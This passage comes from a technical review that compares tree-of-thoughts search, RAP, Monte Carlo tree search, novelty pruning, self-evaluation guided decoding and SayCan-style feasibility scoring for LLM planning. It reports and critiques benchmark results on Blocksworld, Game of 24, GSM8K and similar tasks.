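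### Creative writing and mini crosswords

For creative writing, the model received four random sentences and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of those sentences. One was "It caught him off guard that space smelled of seared steak." The model wrote five plans and voted five times for the best one, then wrote five passages from that plan and voted again.

The task has no correct answer, so GPT-4 scored the passages for coherence from 1 to 10. Over 100 sets of sentences, direct answers averaged 6.19, chain of thought 6.93 and tree of thoughts 7.56. Some of the researchers also compared chain-of-thought and tree-of-thoughts passages in pairs, without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred tree of thoughts in 41 pairs and chain of thought in 21, and found the other 38 about equal.

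Having GPT-4 repeatedly revise a single direct answer is simpler and did just as well, raising the score from 6.19 to 7.67. The tree in this task has only two levels and keeps one candidate at each, so the method does little searching.

The mini crosswords come closer to what planners mean by search. Each puzzle is a 5 × 5 grid with ten clues. The program uses depth-first search, filling in one word at a time. After each word, it works out which letters the remaining answers must contain and asks the model whether each clue can still be answered. If the first column, whose clue is "To heap", reads "tm_s_", no word fits, so the program backtracks.

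*Tree of Thoughts* reports these results on 20 puzzles, in per cent:

| Method | Correct letters | Correct words | Whole puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 40.6 | 15.6 | 1 |
| Tree of thoughts | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| Tree of thoughts without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 5 |
| Tree of thoughts without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |

Backtracking accounted for most of the gain in correct words. Pruning, which means abandoning partial solutions that the model rates as impossible, helped on average but sometimes made the search abandon correct grids because the model rated them wrongly. For example, GPT-4 treated the rare word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search found the full solution to four puzzles, three of which the normal version could not solve within its limit of 100 steps, but its rule for choosing a final answer selected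 only one of the four. The test had only 20 puzzles, too few to show much about how often bad ratings matter.

### Was it built for question answering?

Yao and colleagues chose their three tasks for tree of thoughts because a model that writes from left to right, without exploring alternatives, does badly on them. Gestrin and colleagues group the method with those built mainly for question answering, but that description fits it poorly. When Yao and colleagues tried it on 100 questions from each of two question-answering benchmarks, it scored only slightly higher than chain of thought, with 90% compared with 86% on GSM8K and 83% compared with 82% on StrategyQA. They thought the method was unnecessary for tasks that GPT-4 already did well.

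The original tests of tree of thoughts don't show that it suits planning. A Game of 24 solution took three equations and a crossword took at most ten words, while some Blocksworld plans in PlanBench take 16 actions. The searches also couldn't loop, because every equation uses up a number and every crossword word fills in squares, whereas a Blocksworld planner can pick up a block and put it down again forever.

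Yao and colleagues also wrote the prompts for each task by hand. In Game of 24, the proposal prompt has one task-specific example, the rating prompt has eight, and the prompt for the final equation has five solved puzzles. The code that tracks the remaining numbers also uses a hand-written state format, and the crossword program needs code that turns filled-in words into letter patterns. Only creative writing and the two question-answering benchmarks used general prompts without examples, and the method improved results least on those tasks.

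In *Algorithm of Thoughts*, Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2023) similarly objected to the number of calls, the need for examples of how to rate each partial solution, and the special code for reading the model's output. Their prompt instead contains a written-out search, including dead ends and returns to earlier steps, which the model imitates in one or two long outputs. They report better results than tree of thoughts on the tasks they tested, with far fewer tokens. Their method removes the extra code but still needs solved examples, which they based on records of their own searches.

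### Counting the calls

The cost of a breadth-first search is easy to work out. Take the Game of 24 settings, with five states kept at each step and three ratings for each candidate, and assume that the model proposes eight next steps for every state. Counting each sampled output as one call gives:

- 1 + 8 × 3 = 25 calls for the first step, which has only one state to extend
- 5 + 5 × 8 × 3 = 125 calls for each later step
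- 25 + 125 × (*T* − 1) calls for a solution with *T* steps

A three-step puzzle therefore needs up to 275 calls, and a 16-step plan up to 1,900. Writing out the final answer adds a few more. A vote over 40 samples takes 40 calls regardless of the plan's length, but each call has to produce a whole plan.

Nearly all of the calls are ratings, 264 out of 275 for the three-step puzzle. Ratings are short, so the search uses fewer tokens than the number of calls suggests. Tree of thoughts used about 5,500 output tokens on a Game of 24 puzzle, slightly fewer than 100 chains of thought. Across tasks, Yao and colleagues estimated that it could need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a single chain, and suggested stopping as soon as the search finds a solution.

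The number of calls grows in proportion to the length of the solution only because the program keeps just five states at each step. Without this limit, eight proposals per state would produce 512 partial solutions after three steps and about 281 trillion after 16. With the limit, at least one workable state must be rated highly enough to stay among the five at every step, so the risk of losing all workable states grows with the length of the solution.

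### More search on maths and puzzles

Many researchers have since replaced breadth-first search with Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods used by the game-playing program AlphaZero. The search runs many simulations, each of which follows a path down the tree, adds new steps at the end, scores them and passes the score back to every state along the path. Over time these scores indicate which early steps tend to lead to good states, and the search can return to a branch it had explored little.

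A bigger budget should make such a search better, but it doesn't always. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, a paper at the planning conference ICAPS, tested this on GSM8K and Game of 24. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on each task, and trained a second network to score partial solutions. They then compared the standard search with a version that divides its simulations differently. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent:

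| Search budget | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, modified | Game of 24, standard | Game of 24, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 56.7 | 57.9 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Large | 53.6 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

On GSM8K, the standard search scored three points lower at the large budget than at the medium one, despite using more than twice as many tokens. The drop on Game of 24 is about the same size as the variation between settings, so the score there may only have levelled off.

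Ugadiarov and colleagues found that in the failed cases, the search kept returning to the same few steps and then chose the one it had visited most. Their version spreads the simulations more evenly and eliminates candidates in rounds. With 24 simulations and eight candidate steps, each candidate gets one simulation, the best four then get two each, and the best two get four each. This restored steady but small gains. Going from the medium to the large budget added 0.5 points on GSM8K and 1.9 on Game of 24.

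Longer solutions cause a different problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, argue that ordinary tree search spends most of its budget on the first few steps, because the number of branches grows so fast. It then runs out and has to finish the solution in one pass, without any checks. They tested several searches on maths, coding and logic problems, aiming for 16 complete answers per problem. These are averages over four benchmarks for each model:

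| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens | Qwen3 14B: accuracy (%) | Qwen3 14B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 39.6 | – | 31.5 | – |
| Best-rated of 16 answers | 54.3 | 15,100 | 38.8 | 36,400 |
| Beam search | 56.9 | 10,400 | 40.7 | 47,900 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1 | 65,100 | 41.2 | 115,400 |
| Width-limited tree search | 62.4 | 21,300 | 45.7 | 29,700 |

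Monte Carlo tree search used two to six times as many tokens as beam search without improving results enough to justify them. This casts some doubt on the idea that backtracking makes tree search worthwhile, since beam search never backtracks.

Xu and colleagues propose width-limited tree search, which keeps backtracking but caps the number of states (partial solutions) at each depth. Once a depth is full, the program may extend only states at that depth or deeper, which pushes the search towards finished answers. With a cap of *W* states per depth, a maximum depth of *D* and a target of *N* finished answers, the basic version generates at most *W* × *D* + *N* states.

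Backtracking does seem to matter in this version. With Qwen3 14B, the search succeeded in 111 attempts at problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and in 19 of these it recovered after first reaching a wrong final answer. But the scorer mattered more than the search method. When Xu and colleagues replaced the Llama model's separately trained scorer with the model's own ratings of its steps, the average for width-limited search fell from 62.4% to 45.1%, a larger gap than between any two search methods in their Llama tests.

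Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey, reach a similar view of when search pays. It works best when something can reliably check the final answer, such as a numeric checker in maths or unit tests for code. They advise against it in three situations:

- The scorer's ratings have little to do with whether the final answer is correct, in which case more search can make results worse.
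- The problem is short or easy.
- Checking takes up so much of the budget that little is left for exploring.

In those cases they recommend ranking a few complete answers or taking a small vote. They also suggest using roughly 20–30% of the computation for evaluation, whereas ratings make up 96% of the calls in the Game of 24 search.

Planning meets the main condition for search because a validator can check a finished plan with certainty. But tree of thoughts chooses among unfinished plans, using only the model's own ratings.

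## What happened when tree of thoughts was given planning problems?

On most planning tests, tree of thoughts solved fewer problems than a single prompt that asked for the whole plan. The search could explore only the actions the model generated, and many of those were illegal. Tree of thoughts did much better when a program supplied the legal actions, or when the model reasoned at length before each step.

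### GPT-4 in seven domains

In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) mainly tested a system in which GPT-4 translates a problem into PDDL for a classical planner. For comparison, they had GPT-4 plan on its own, either from a direct prompt or with tree of thoughts. They took seven domains from past planning competitions and generated 20 problems for each. In Grippers, for example, robots with two grippers carry objects between rooms, and in Tyreworld a robot changes flat tyres.

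They adapted the breadth-first search from the original tree-of-thoughts code. At each state GPT-4 listed the available actions, then rated each new path by how likely it was to reach the goal. Every search had a limit of 200 seconds. These are the shares of correct plans, in per cent, including plans that were longer than necessary:

| Domain | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with an example plan | Tree of thoughts |
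|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| Grippers | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Storage | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Tyreworld | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Barman, Floortile, Termes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tree of thoughts solved 5 of the 140 problems, compared with 17 for the direct prompt and 24 for the direct prompt with an example. Each domain had only 20 problems, so a gap of 15 percentage points is just three problems, but tree of thoughts did not beat either prompt in any domain.

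Gestrin and colleagues describe the two direct prompts as zero-shot and one-shot chain of thought. Liu and colleagues say only that one prompt included an example plan and the other did not, and they mention no instruction to reason first. The safer conclusion is that tree of thoughts did worse than a plain request for a plan, and that the test did not include chain of thought.

### How much did the time limit matter?

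Liu and colleagues gave two reasons for the poor result. The search made so many calls to GPT-4 that it ran out of time on most problems. GPT-4 also often failed to identify when a plan had reached the goal, although it ranked the partial plans reasonably well.

They do not report the number of calls, but it can be roughly estimated from the Game of 24 settings, which need up to 25 calls for the first step and 125 for each later one. If each call took a second and the calls ran one after another, 200 seconds would cover two steps and part of a third. A six-action plan would need up to 650 calls, or about 11 minutes. A direct prompt needs only one call, so the 200-second limit put the search at a large disadvantage.

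Liu and colleagues ran no test with a longer time limit, so we can't tell how many searches would have succeeded with more time. Some of the timeouts may also have come from the other problem, since a search continues until its time is up if the goal is reached but not recognized. A short program that compared each state with the goal could have prevented this.

More time would probably have made little difference in Barman, Floortile and Termes, where the direct prompts solved nothing either. For example, in Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles, GPT-4 told a robot to paint a tile that was not next to it. A search that gets its actions from the same model would probably include the same mistakes. The time limit could have changed the result in Blocksworld and Grippers, where GPT-4 found some correct plans without any search.

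### RAP: the model predicts, a program lists the legal actions

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports much better results from a related method, RAP (Reasoning via Planning). RAP uses the language model both as an agent, which helps to choose actions, and as a "world model", which predicts the state each action leads to. A Monte Carlo tree search then explores these predicted states.

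In each round, as the search moves down the tree, the program picks at every state *s* the action *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *w* √( ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*) ),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward that earlier rounds suggest will follow from the action, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the state, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and *w* controls how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

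Suppose *w* is 1 and the search has tried one action eight times, with a *Q* of 0.6, and another action once, with a *Q* of 0.3. The formula gives 1.12 for the first and 1.78 for the second, so the search tries the second action again despite its lower *Q*. If that *Q* is still 0.3 after three more tries, the values are 1.16 and 1.09, and the search returns to the first action.

When RAP's search reaches an unexplored state, it simulates the rest of the plan by repeatedly taking the action with the highest immediate reward until it reaches the goal or a depth limit. After a fixed number of rounds, RAP returns one of the paths it has found, usually the one with the highest reward.

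In Blocksworld, RAP relies on much more than the model:

- A program works out which actions the rules allow in the current state, so the search never has to consider an action that is illegal there.
- The model describes what an action changes, such as "the hand was empty and is now holding the brown block", and the program updates the state. The prompt for this includes worked examples from Blocksworld.
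- One part of the reward is the probability that the model assigns to the action, after reading four solved Blocksworld problems.
- The other part counts how many of the goal's conditions the new state meets, with a very large bonus for meeting all of them.

Hao and colleagues tested RAP with LLaMA-33B, an open model from 2023, on 201 problems with at most five blocks. They grouped the problems by the length of the shortest plan. The figures are percentages solved:

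| Method | 2 actions | 4 actions | 6 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B, any of ten plans correct | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50 | 63 | 40 |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 10 rounds | 100 | 86 | 26 |
| RAP with LLaMA-33B, 20 rounds | 100 | 88 | 42 |

With 20 rounds, RAP solved 64% of all the problems, compared with about 48% for the much stronger GPT-4. Hao and colleagues label the single-plan rows "chain of thought", but the prompts contain four problems with their lists of actions and no reasoning in between. The model writes one action after another, as in Liu and colleagues' test of a direct prompt with an example.

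RAP's advantage over ten sampled plans is evidence that the search itself is useful, because the second row already assumes perfect checking of the finished plans. But RAP's program filtered out illegal actions, while the sampled plans could contain them. The table has no version of RAP in which the model proposes its own actions, so we can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of the filter.

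Hao and colleagues did test different ways of scoring the steps:

| Reward used in the search | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The model's judgement of whether the step is correct | 14 |
| Number of goal conditions met | 21 |
| Probability of the action | 46 |
| Probability and goal conditions | 88 |
| All three | 91 |

Legal actions alone were not enough, since the search solved almost nothing without a reward. The model's own judgement, the kind of score that tree of thoughts uses, was the weakest of the three rewards and added only three points when combined with the other two. The probability of the action was the strongest single reward, but it came from a prompt with four solved problems. Counting the goal conditions met did poorly alone, as the three-block problem would suggest, because a planner can satisfy one condition and then have to undo it.

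A further test used a larger model, Llama 2 70B, on all 602 Blocksworld problems. With four solved examples chosen at random, RAP solved 51% of the problems, compared with 5% when the model generated a single plan. When the examples had the same minimum number of actions as the test problem, RAP solved 65%, compared with 8% for a single plan. Choosing examples this way requires knowing the length of the shortest plan in advance. Even with that help, RAP solved only 32% of the problems that needed 12 actions.

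RAP therefore uses every kind of help that a planner without domain-specific examples lacks. Its results show how well search can work when the actions are legal and the scores are informative, but not whether a model can produce legal actions or informative scores from a description of the rules.

### When does a tree beat a chain?

Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, tried to explain why tree search helps on only some tasks. They argue that a chain of thought works well when the next step is easy to choose, and that a tree is worth the extra computation when choosing is hard but the possible steps and the goal are easy to recognise, because the search can then make up for poor choices by trying more steps.

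School maths suits chains of reasoning better than tree search. Kang and colleagues could solve 49 of 50 GSM8K problems by repeatedly finding an equation with one unknown and solving it. When they gave both methods the same token budget, self-consistency beat tree of thoughts.

Planning a trip by air favours tree of thoughts over chain of thought. To write a route directly, a model has to know the next city to fly to for every pair of current city and destination, which is nearly 10,000 pairs for 100 cities. With tree search, the model only needs to know the direct flights from each city, or 1,000 facts if each city has ten connections, and a program searches those flights for a route. With GPT-3.5, tree of thoughts did slightly better than chain of thought on routes between large cities and much better on routes between mid-sized ones.

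Blocksworld looks similar. With *K* blocks there are 2*K*² possible actions, so 200 for ten blocks, and each has only a few preconditions and effects to learn. The number of arrangements is at most

*K*! × 2^(*K* − 1),

or about 1.9 billion for ten blocks. This formula counts the same towers again when a description lists them in a different order, and without that repetition there are about 59 million. A model that had no general rule for choosing actions would need to know the right action for each of these arrangements and each possible goal.

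This argument for a tree is weaker when a plan only has to be valid, not short. Finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Finding any valid plan is easy, because you can put every block on the table and then build each tower from the bottom up. A chain of thought that followed this rule would need no search, although its plans would often be longer than necessary.

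Kang and colleagues tested their account on four-block problems from RAP's test set, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They removed the help of RAP's program, so the model had to propose actions and recognise the goal as well as predict states. This simple tree of thoughts did worse than asking for a plan directly. The models had not learned the actions' preconditions from the few examples in the prompt, and illegal actions disrupted the search. Self-consistency, with 10 or 100 samples, did only slightly better than one chain.

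They then made the model explain why each action was legal before proposing it. For example, before suggesting "stack x on y", it had to write that the hand holds x and nothing is on top of y. Almost all the proposed actions were now legal, and this version did best of all the methods they tried, even though the model's ratings were still inaccurate.

This fits their account, with the added condition that a tree can compensate for a model's bad choices among legal actions but can't build a valid plan from illegal ones. Kang and colleagues traced the failure of their simple version to illegal actions, which makes the time limit a less complete explanation of Liu and colleagues' result. Their improved version still had Blocksworld examples in its prompt, so it didn't test planning from the rules alone.

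### A perfect simulator and a limit of 20 queries

Another way to deal with illegal actions is to have a simulator reject them. *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this in a version of tree of thoughts called Tree of Interaction. The model still proposes actions and rates states as "impossible", "maybe" or "certain", but a simulator computes the result of each action and returns an error if the action is illegal.

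With 20 simulator queries allowed for each of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, depth-first tree of thoughts solved 37% and the breadth-first version 29%. An agent that chose one action at a time and saw the result of each solved 52%. After some rewording, a single prompt with no feedback did better than that agent. The best method solved 78% by writing a whole plan, receiving an error message from the simulator and trying again.

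The simulator removed errors about states and legal actions, so those errors can't explain the low scores, which are probably partly due to the query limit. A search that keeps two states and tries two actions for each uses four queries per step and would run out after five steps. A method that writes a complete plan uses one query per action, so it can test plans of up to 20 actions. Like the 200-second limit, the query limit penalises methods that explore many branches.

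But Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found a weakness that a larger budget would not fix. The model rated each state without seeing what the search had already tried, so the search could return to states it had already visited. The depth-first version also solved only 4 of 100 Logistics problems and 31 of 100 Grippers problems.

For each Blocksworld problem, the breadth-first search made about 40 calls to the model and used 32,000 tokens, and the depth-first search made 28 calls and used 23,000 tokens. A single prompt used fewer than 600 tokens.

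### A search with only the rules

Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, come closest to testing tree of thoughts on a model that knows a domain's rules but has seen no solved problems from it. They used Qwen3 14B, an open model small enough to run locally, and ran each test with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The prompt explained the rules of Blocksworld in English and gave the initial state and the goal.

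In the paper's basic search, the model proposes the next step, works out the resulting state and decides whether the plan is complete. The program explores the tree without the original method's separate stage for rating partial plans. To keep the search manageable, the paper uses problems that can be solved in at most eight actions, and limits the search to two possible next steps at each state and a depth of eight. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Hamm, 2025), the bachelor's thesis that preceded the paper, adds that the problems had four blocks and needed about six actions on average.

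At first the search solved none of the 50 problems. The model kept confusing "pick up" with "unstack". The rules already stated the difference, but Hamm and Ajanovic added an example: a red block on top of a blue one can't be picked up and must be unstacked. After this and further changes to the wording, the search solved at most 11 of the 50 problems, according to the thesis and the paper's text, although the paper's table lists 7.

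With thinking mode on, it solved 47. It used 229,000 tokens per problem with thinking off and 330,000 with thinking on. Four blocks and one hand allow only 125 states, so an ordinary program could check them all almost instantly.

The added example illustrated a rule and did not solve a problem, so the prompt still counts as a domain description. But someone had to study the model's mistakes in Blocksworld to choose that rule, and a user with a new domain would have to do the same.

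Repeated calls also made some mistakes worse, because each call builds on earlier output and one error can ruin everything that follows. In one case from the thesis, a yellow block stood on a blue one. The model's output correctly called for unstacking the yellow block, but wrongly required the blue block to be clear first, when the actual rule requires the yellow block to be clear. The blue block could not be clear while the yellow one was on it, so the model kept repeating the same few sentences.

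Using separate calls for the action and the resulting state gave worse results in Blocksworld, possibly because more calls meant more chances for mistakes. Hamm and Ajanovic had expected it to give better results. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 50, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets. All the figures are for depth-first search, and "pruned" means that repeated states were discarded, using a method explained in the next part.

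| Domain | Version | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | One call per step | 11 (229,000) | 47 (330,000) |
| Blocksworld | One call per step, pruned | 5 (146,000) | 42 (18,000) |
| Blocksworld | Separate calls | 7 (438,000) | 45 (686,000) |
| Blocksworld | Separate calls, pruned | 5 (1,038,000) | 33 (43,000) |
| Logistics | One call per step | 24 (101,000) | 47 (69,000) |
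| Logistics | One call per step, pruned | 19 (12,000) | 48 (9,000) |
| Logistics | Separate calls | 19 (100,000) | 48 (204,000) |
| Logistics | Separate calls, pruned | 24 (83,000) | 24 (43,000) |

The paper also reports breadth-first results for Blocksworld, including a score of 49 out of 50 without pruning. The unpruned figures are probably a copying error. They are all identical to those in the paper's table for MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and Hamm's thesis says that breadth-first search without pruning was too expensive to run on Blocksworld.

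The Logistics results are the best evidence that the method can transfer to a new domain. Hamm and Ajanovic had tuned their prompts on Blocksworld, and for Logistics they changed only the domain description. The search still solved 24 of 50 problems without thinking and 47 with it.

It is less clear how much of this success came from the search. For Logistics, the paper gives no score for simply asking the model for a plan. For Blocksworld, this plain prompt solved 3 of 50 problems without thinking and 23 with it, so the search appears to have solved 24 more in thinking mode. But the thesis introduces the limit of eight actions only when it turns to the tree search, after the plain-prompt test, so the plain prompt may have faced longer and harder problems. Neither work makes clear whether the plain prompt included the added example about unstacking.

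Thinking mode made a much larger difference than any change to the search. In Blocksworld, it raised the basic search's score from 11 to 47, and the model was already reasoning at length inside each step. Stronger models may not need the tree on problems of this size, since GPT-5 solved all the Blocksworld problems from a plain prompt.

### Discarding repeated states

Hamm and Ajanovic mainly wanted to reduce the computation the search needed. They borrowed a measure called novelty from classical planning. A state's novelty is the size of the smallest combination of facts in it that has not occurred in any earlier state. If a single fact is true for the first time, the novelty is 1. If every fact has appeared before but two of them are true together for the first time, it is 2. A planner can discard states whose novelty is above a chosen number, and many domains remain solvable with a limit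 of 1 or 2 if the planner works on one part of the goal at a time.

This version shows the language model a list of earlier states and asks whether the new one is novel, yes or no, without any counting. In practice the model mostly detected exact repeats, which is still useful in Blocksworld, where a search can loop.

Pruning worked best with thinking mode on and one call per step. In Blocksworld it cut token use from 330,000 to 18,000, a factor of about 18, but the number of problems solved fell from 47 to 42. In Logistics it cut token use from 69,000 to 9,000, and the search solved one more problem. Hamm and Ajanovic report that pruning reduces token use by a factor of up to 20 with the same performance, but in their depth-first planning tests, the reduction without a loss in problems solved was closer to a factor of eight.

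Other versions did worse. With separate calls and thinking on, pruning cut the number of Logistics problems solved from 48 to 24. Without thinking, the extra questions about novelty more than doubled the tokens used by the separate-call version in Blocksworld. Hamm also asked the model to estimate novelty as a number, which is closer to the classical method. This solved 37 of 50 Blocksworld problems with thinking on, at 39,000 tokens each, and one without thinking.

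If the model wrote every state in a fixed format, a program could detect exact repeats with very little computation. Hamm and Ajanovic avoided this because they wanted a method that worked on free text in any domain. Planning problems with formal rules already have such a format, so most of the saving from pruning would not require a language model.

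## How does guided decoding work, and can it steer a plan?

Tree of thoughts usually relies on the model's ratings to choose among partial solutions. Guided decoding also uses the probability the model gave each step while writing it. A program combines this probability with the model's judgement of whether the step is correct, and keeps the chains of steps that score best. If the combined score were reliable, it could steer a plan away from a bad action before the model built on it.

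### Three uses of the term

Researchers use "guided decoding" and similar names for three techniques that do different jobs:

- Scoring reasoning steps is the sense meant here. It comes from Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, and the model itself supplies the scores.
- Forcing output into a format means blocking every token that would break a fixed grammar, such as the syntax of PDDL.
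- Weighting a robot's actions by feasibility means multiplying the model's probability for an action by an estimate, usually from a separate model, of whether the robot can carry it out.

A grammar prevents spelling and formatting errors, but it does not make a plan valid. When GPT-4 tried to pick up block C with D on top of it, the action was well formed. To rule it out with a grammar, a program would have to track the state and, after every action, restrict the grammar to the actions that were legal at that point. This is the same work done by the program that lists legal actions in RAP.

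### How the model scores its own steps

Xie and colleagues divide a chain of thought into steps *s*₁ to *s*_T. A step is a sentence or, for maths problems, a line of Python. After each candidate step, a second prompt shows the same model the question and the chain so far, and asks whether the latest step is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The correctness score C(*s*ₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the answer "A". The score of the whole chain is

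*E*(*s*₁ … *s*_T) = ∏ₜ P(*s*ₜ | *x*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁)^λ × C(*s*ₜ)^(1 − λ),

where *x* is the question with its prompt, P is the probability of the step, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 only the probability counts, and at λ = 0 only the judgement. Xie and colleagues used 0.5 throughout. (Elsewhere in the paper they swap the two roles of λ, which makes no difference at 0.5.)

Suppose the model has two candidates for the next step. One has a probability of 0.3 and a correctness score of 0.9, and the other has a probability of 0.6 and a correctness score of 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the scores are

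0.3^0.5 × 0.9^0.5 = 0.52 and 0.6^0.5 × 0.2^0.5 = 0.35.

The less probable step scores higher, whereas greedy decoding would probably have chosen the other one. The more probable step would score higher if λ were above about 0.68.

The search is a randomised form of beam search. The program keeps *k* partial chains and samples *n* next steps for each, which gives *nk* candidates. It then draws *k* of them without replacement, with probabilities proportional to

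exp(*E* / τ).

The temperature τ sets how random the draw is. Choosing between the two steps above, the program would pick the better one 59% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 85% of the time at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary beam search. Xie and colleagues used τ = 0 to get one good chain. To get several different chains for a vote, they started with a higher τ and halved it after each step.

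The main experiments kept five chains and sampled 16 continuations of each, so the model judged up to 80 candidates at every step. As in breadth-first tree of thoughts, the search can't return to a chain it has dropped.

### Results on maths and commonsense questions

Xie and colleagues ran most of the tests on Codex, which OpenAI had withdrawn by the time they finished their experiments. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The baselines are the best results in their comparison from ordinary chains or chains written as Python programs, without extra training.

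| Benchmark | One chain | One guided chain | Vote over ordinary chains | Vote over guided chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 72.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 85.5 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 54.1 | 55.9 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 85.2 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 90.3 |
| TabMWP (maths with tables) | 73.2 | 79.1 | 81.8 | 80.9 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 73.2 | 77.2 | – | – |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.9 | 78.6 | – | – |

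The abstract reports gains of 6.34% on GSM8K, 9.56% on AQuA and 5.46% on StrategyQA. These are relative increases, equal to 5.1, 5.6 and 4.0 percentage points.

On GSM8K, one chain from guided decoding used 27,700 tokens and scored about the same as an ordinary vote that used 7,400. A vote over guided chains scored five points higher than the ordinary vote but used 550,000 tokens, about 74 times as many. Xie and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison at roughly equal token counts, using Llama 2 13B, an open model. Guided decoding beat an ordinary vote on all five maths benchmarks, by 0.8 to 5.9 points, and did slightly worse on both commonsense benchmarks.

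Both parts of the score improved accuracy. On GSM8K, Codex reached 80.2% accuracy with the combined score, 77.1% with probability alone and 74.5% with the judgement alone.

Guided decoding helped more on problems that needed longer reasoning, which gives some reason to expect a benefit in planning, where solutions can be long. On GSM8K, it added 5.5 points on problems with fewer than seven steps and 9.8 points on problems with nine or more. On StrategyQA, it added almost nothing on the shortest chains and 3.4 points on the longest. Scoring steps as they appear leaves fewer errors to accumulate.

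But guided decoding was already losing its advantage in 2023. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K with an ordinary chain of thought, and Xie and colleagues could not apply guided decoding to GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide the model's token probabilities.

### What would change in a planning problem

Xie and colleagues tested no planning problems and mentioned planning only as a possible use. Their prompts gave the model more help than a domain description would. For GSM8K, the generation prompt included up to nine solved problems, and the judging prompt included five more with a verdict on every step. The researchers wrote the judging examples by hand, using the baseline model's output on training problems of the same kind.

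The meaning of "correct" would also have to change for planning. A line in a sum is correct if it follows from the question and the earlier lines, but an action can be legal and still be a bad choice. In the three-block problem, picking up B first breaks no rule, so judging it "correct" on that basis would not help a model choose a good plan.

RAP gives a rough indication of how the two parts of the score perform in Blocksworld. Its search did much better using only the probability of each action than using only the model's judgement of each step. RAP did not report a test of just those two combined, and a program had already removed the illegal actions.

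### Feasibility scores for robots

Robotics researchers had a related problem. A language model knows that cleaning up a spill involves a sponge, but it doesn't know whether there is a sponge within reach. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this with SayCan, a system for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". At every step, the system chooses the skill π with the highest value of

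p(ℓ_π | *i*) × p(*c*_π | *s*, ℓ_π).

The language model supplies the first factor, the probability of the skill's description ℓ_π as the next step for instruction *i*. The second factor is the estimated chance that the robot would complete the skill from its current state *s*. The robot carries out the chosen skill, the program adds it to the prompt, and the process repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done".

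With feasibility in place of the correctness score, this gives the same ranking as guided decoding at λ = 0.5, because taking a square root doesn't change which product is larger. The two methods differ in where the second score comes from. Ahn and colleagues trained a separate model by reinforcement learning, mostly in simulation, to estimate the feasibility of picking things up. For the other skills they used simple rules. The feasibility of going somewhere depended on the distance, and putting an object down always counted as feasible.

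They tested the system on 101 instructions, using Google's PaLM as the language model, and three people judged each plan. These are the percentages of correct plans in a replica of the kitchen:

| Instructions | Number | Probability only | Probability and feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 101 | 67 | 84 |
| Dependent on the robot's current situation | 11 | 18 | 64 |
| Long, with many steps | 15 | 67 | 73 |

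Feasibility scores cut the share of wrong plans from 33% to 16%. They helped most when the right action depended on what the robot was already holding or had already done, the kind of fact that preconditions describe. They helped much less with long instructions, where most failures came from the language model stopping too early, for example after bringing only one of two objects.

SayCan also relied on examples in its prompt. With 17 example plans, it planned correctly for 88% of 50 instructions in a text-only simulation. Without examples, it got the steps right for 54% of the instructions, but it usually failed to stop, so only 10% of its plans also ended with "done" as required.

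SayCan has to score every skill at every step, which is slow when there are many. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, applied the same multiplication to tokens. The next token is the one with the highest value of

p_LLM(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁, ℓ) × p_G(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ | *s*),

where ℓ is the instruction, *s* is the state of the world and p_G is the "grounding function". This function has to score unfinished commands. For "pick up" it should give a high score if the robot could pick up anything at all, and once the name of an object appears, only if it could pick up that object. It can be a trained model or a handwritten rule. For safety, Huang and colleagues used a rule that gave a score close to zero to any command with the word "knife" or "red" in it, since red boxes stood for hazards.

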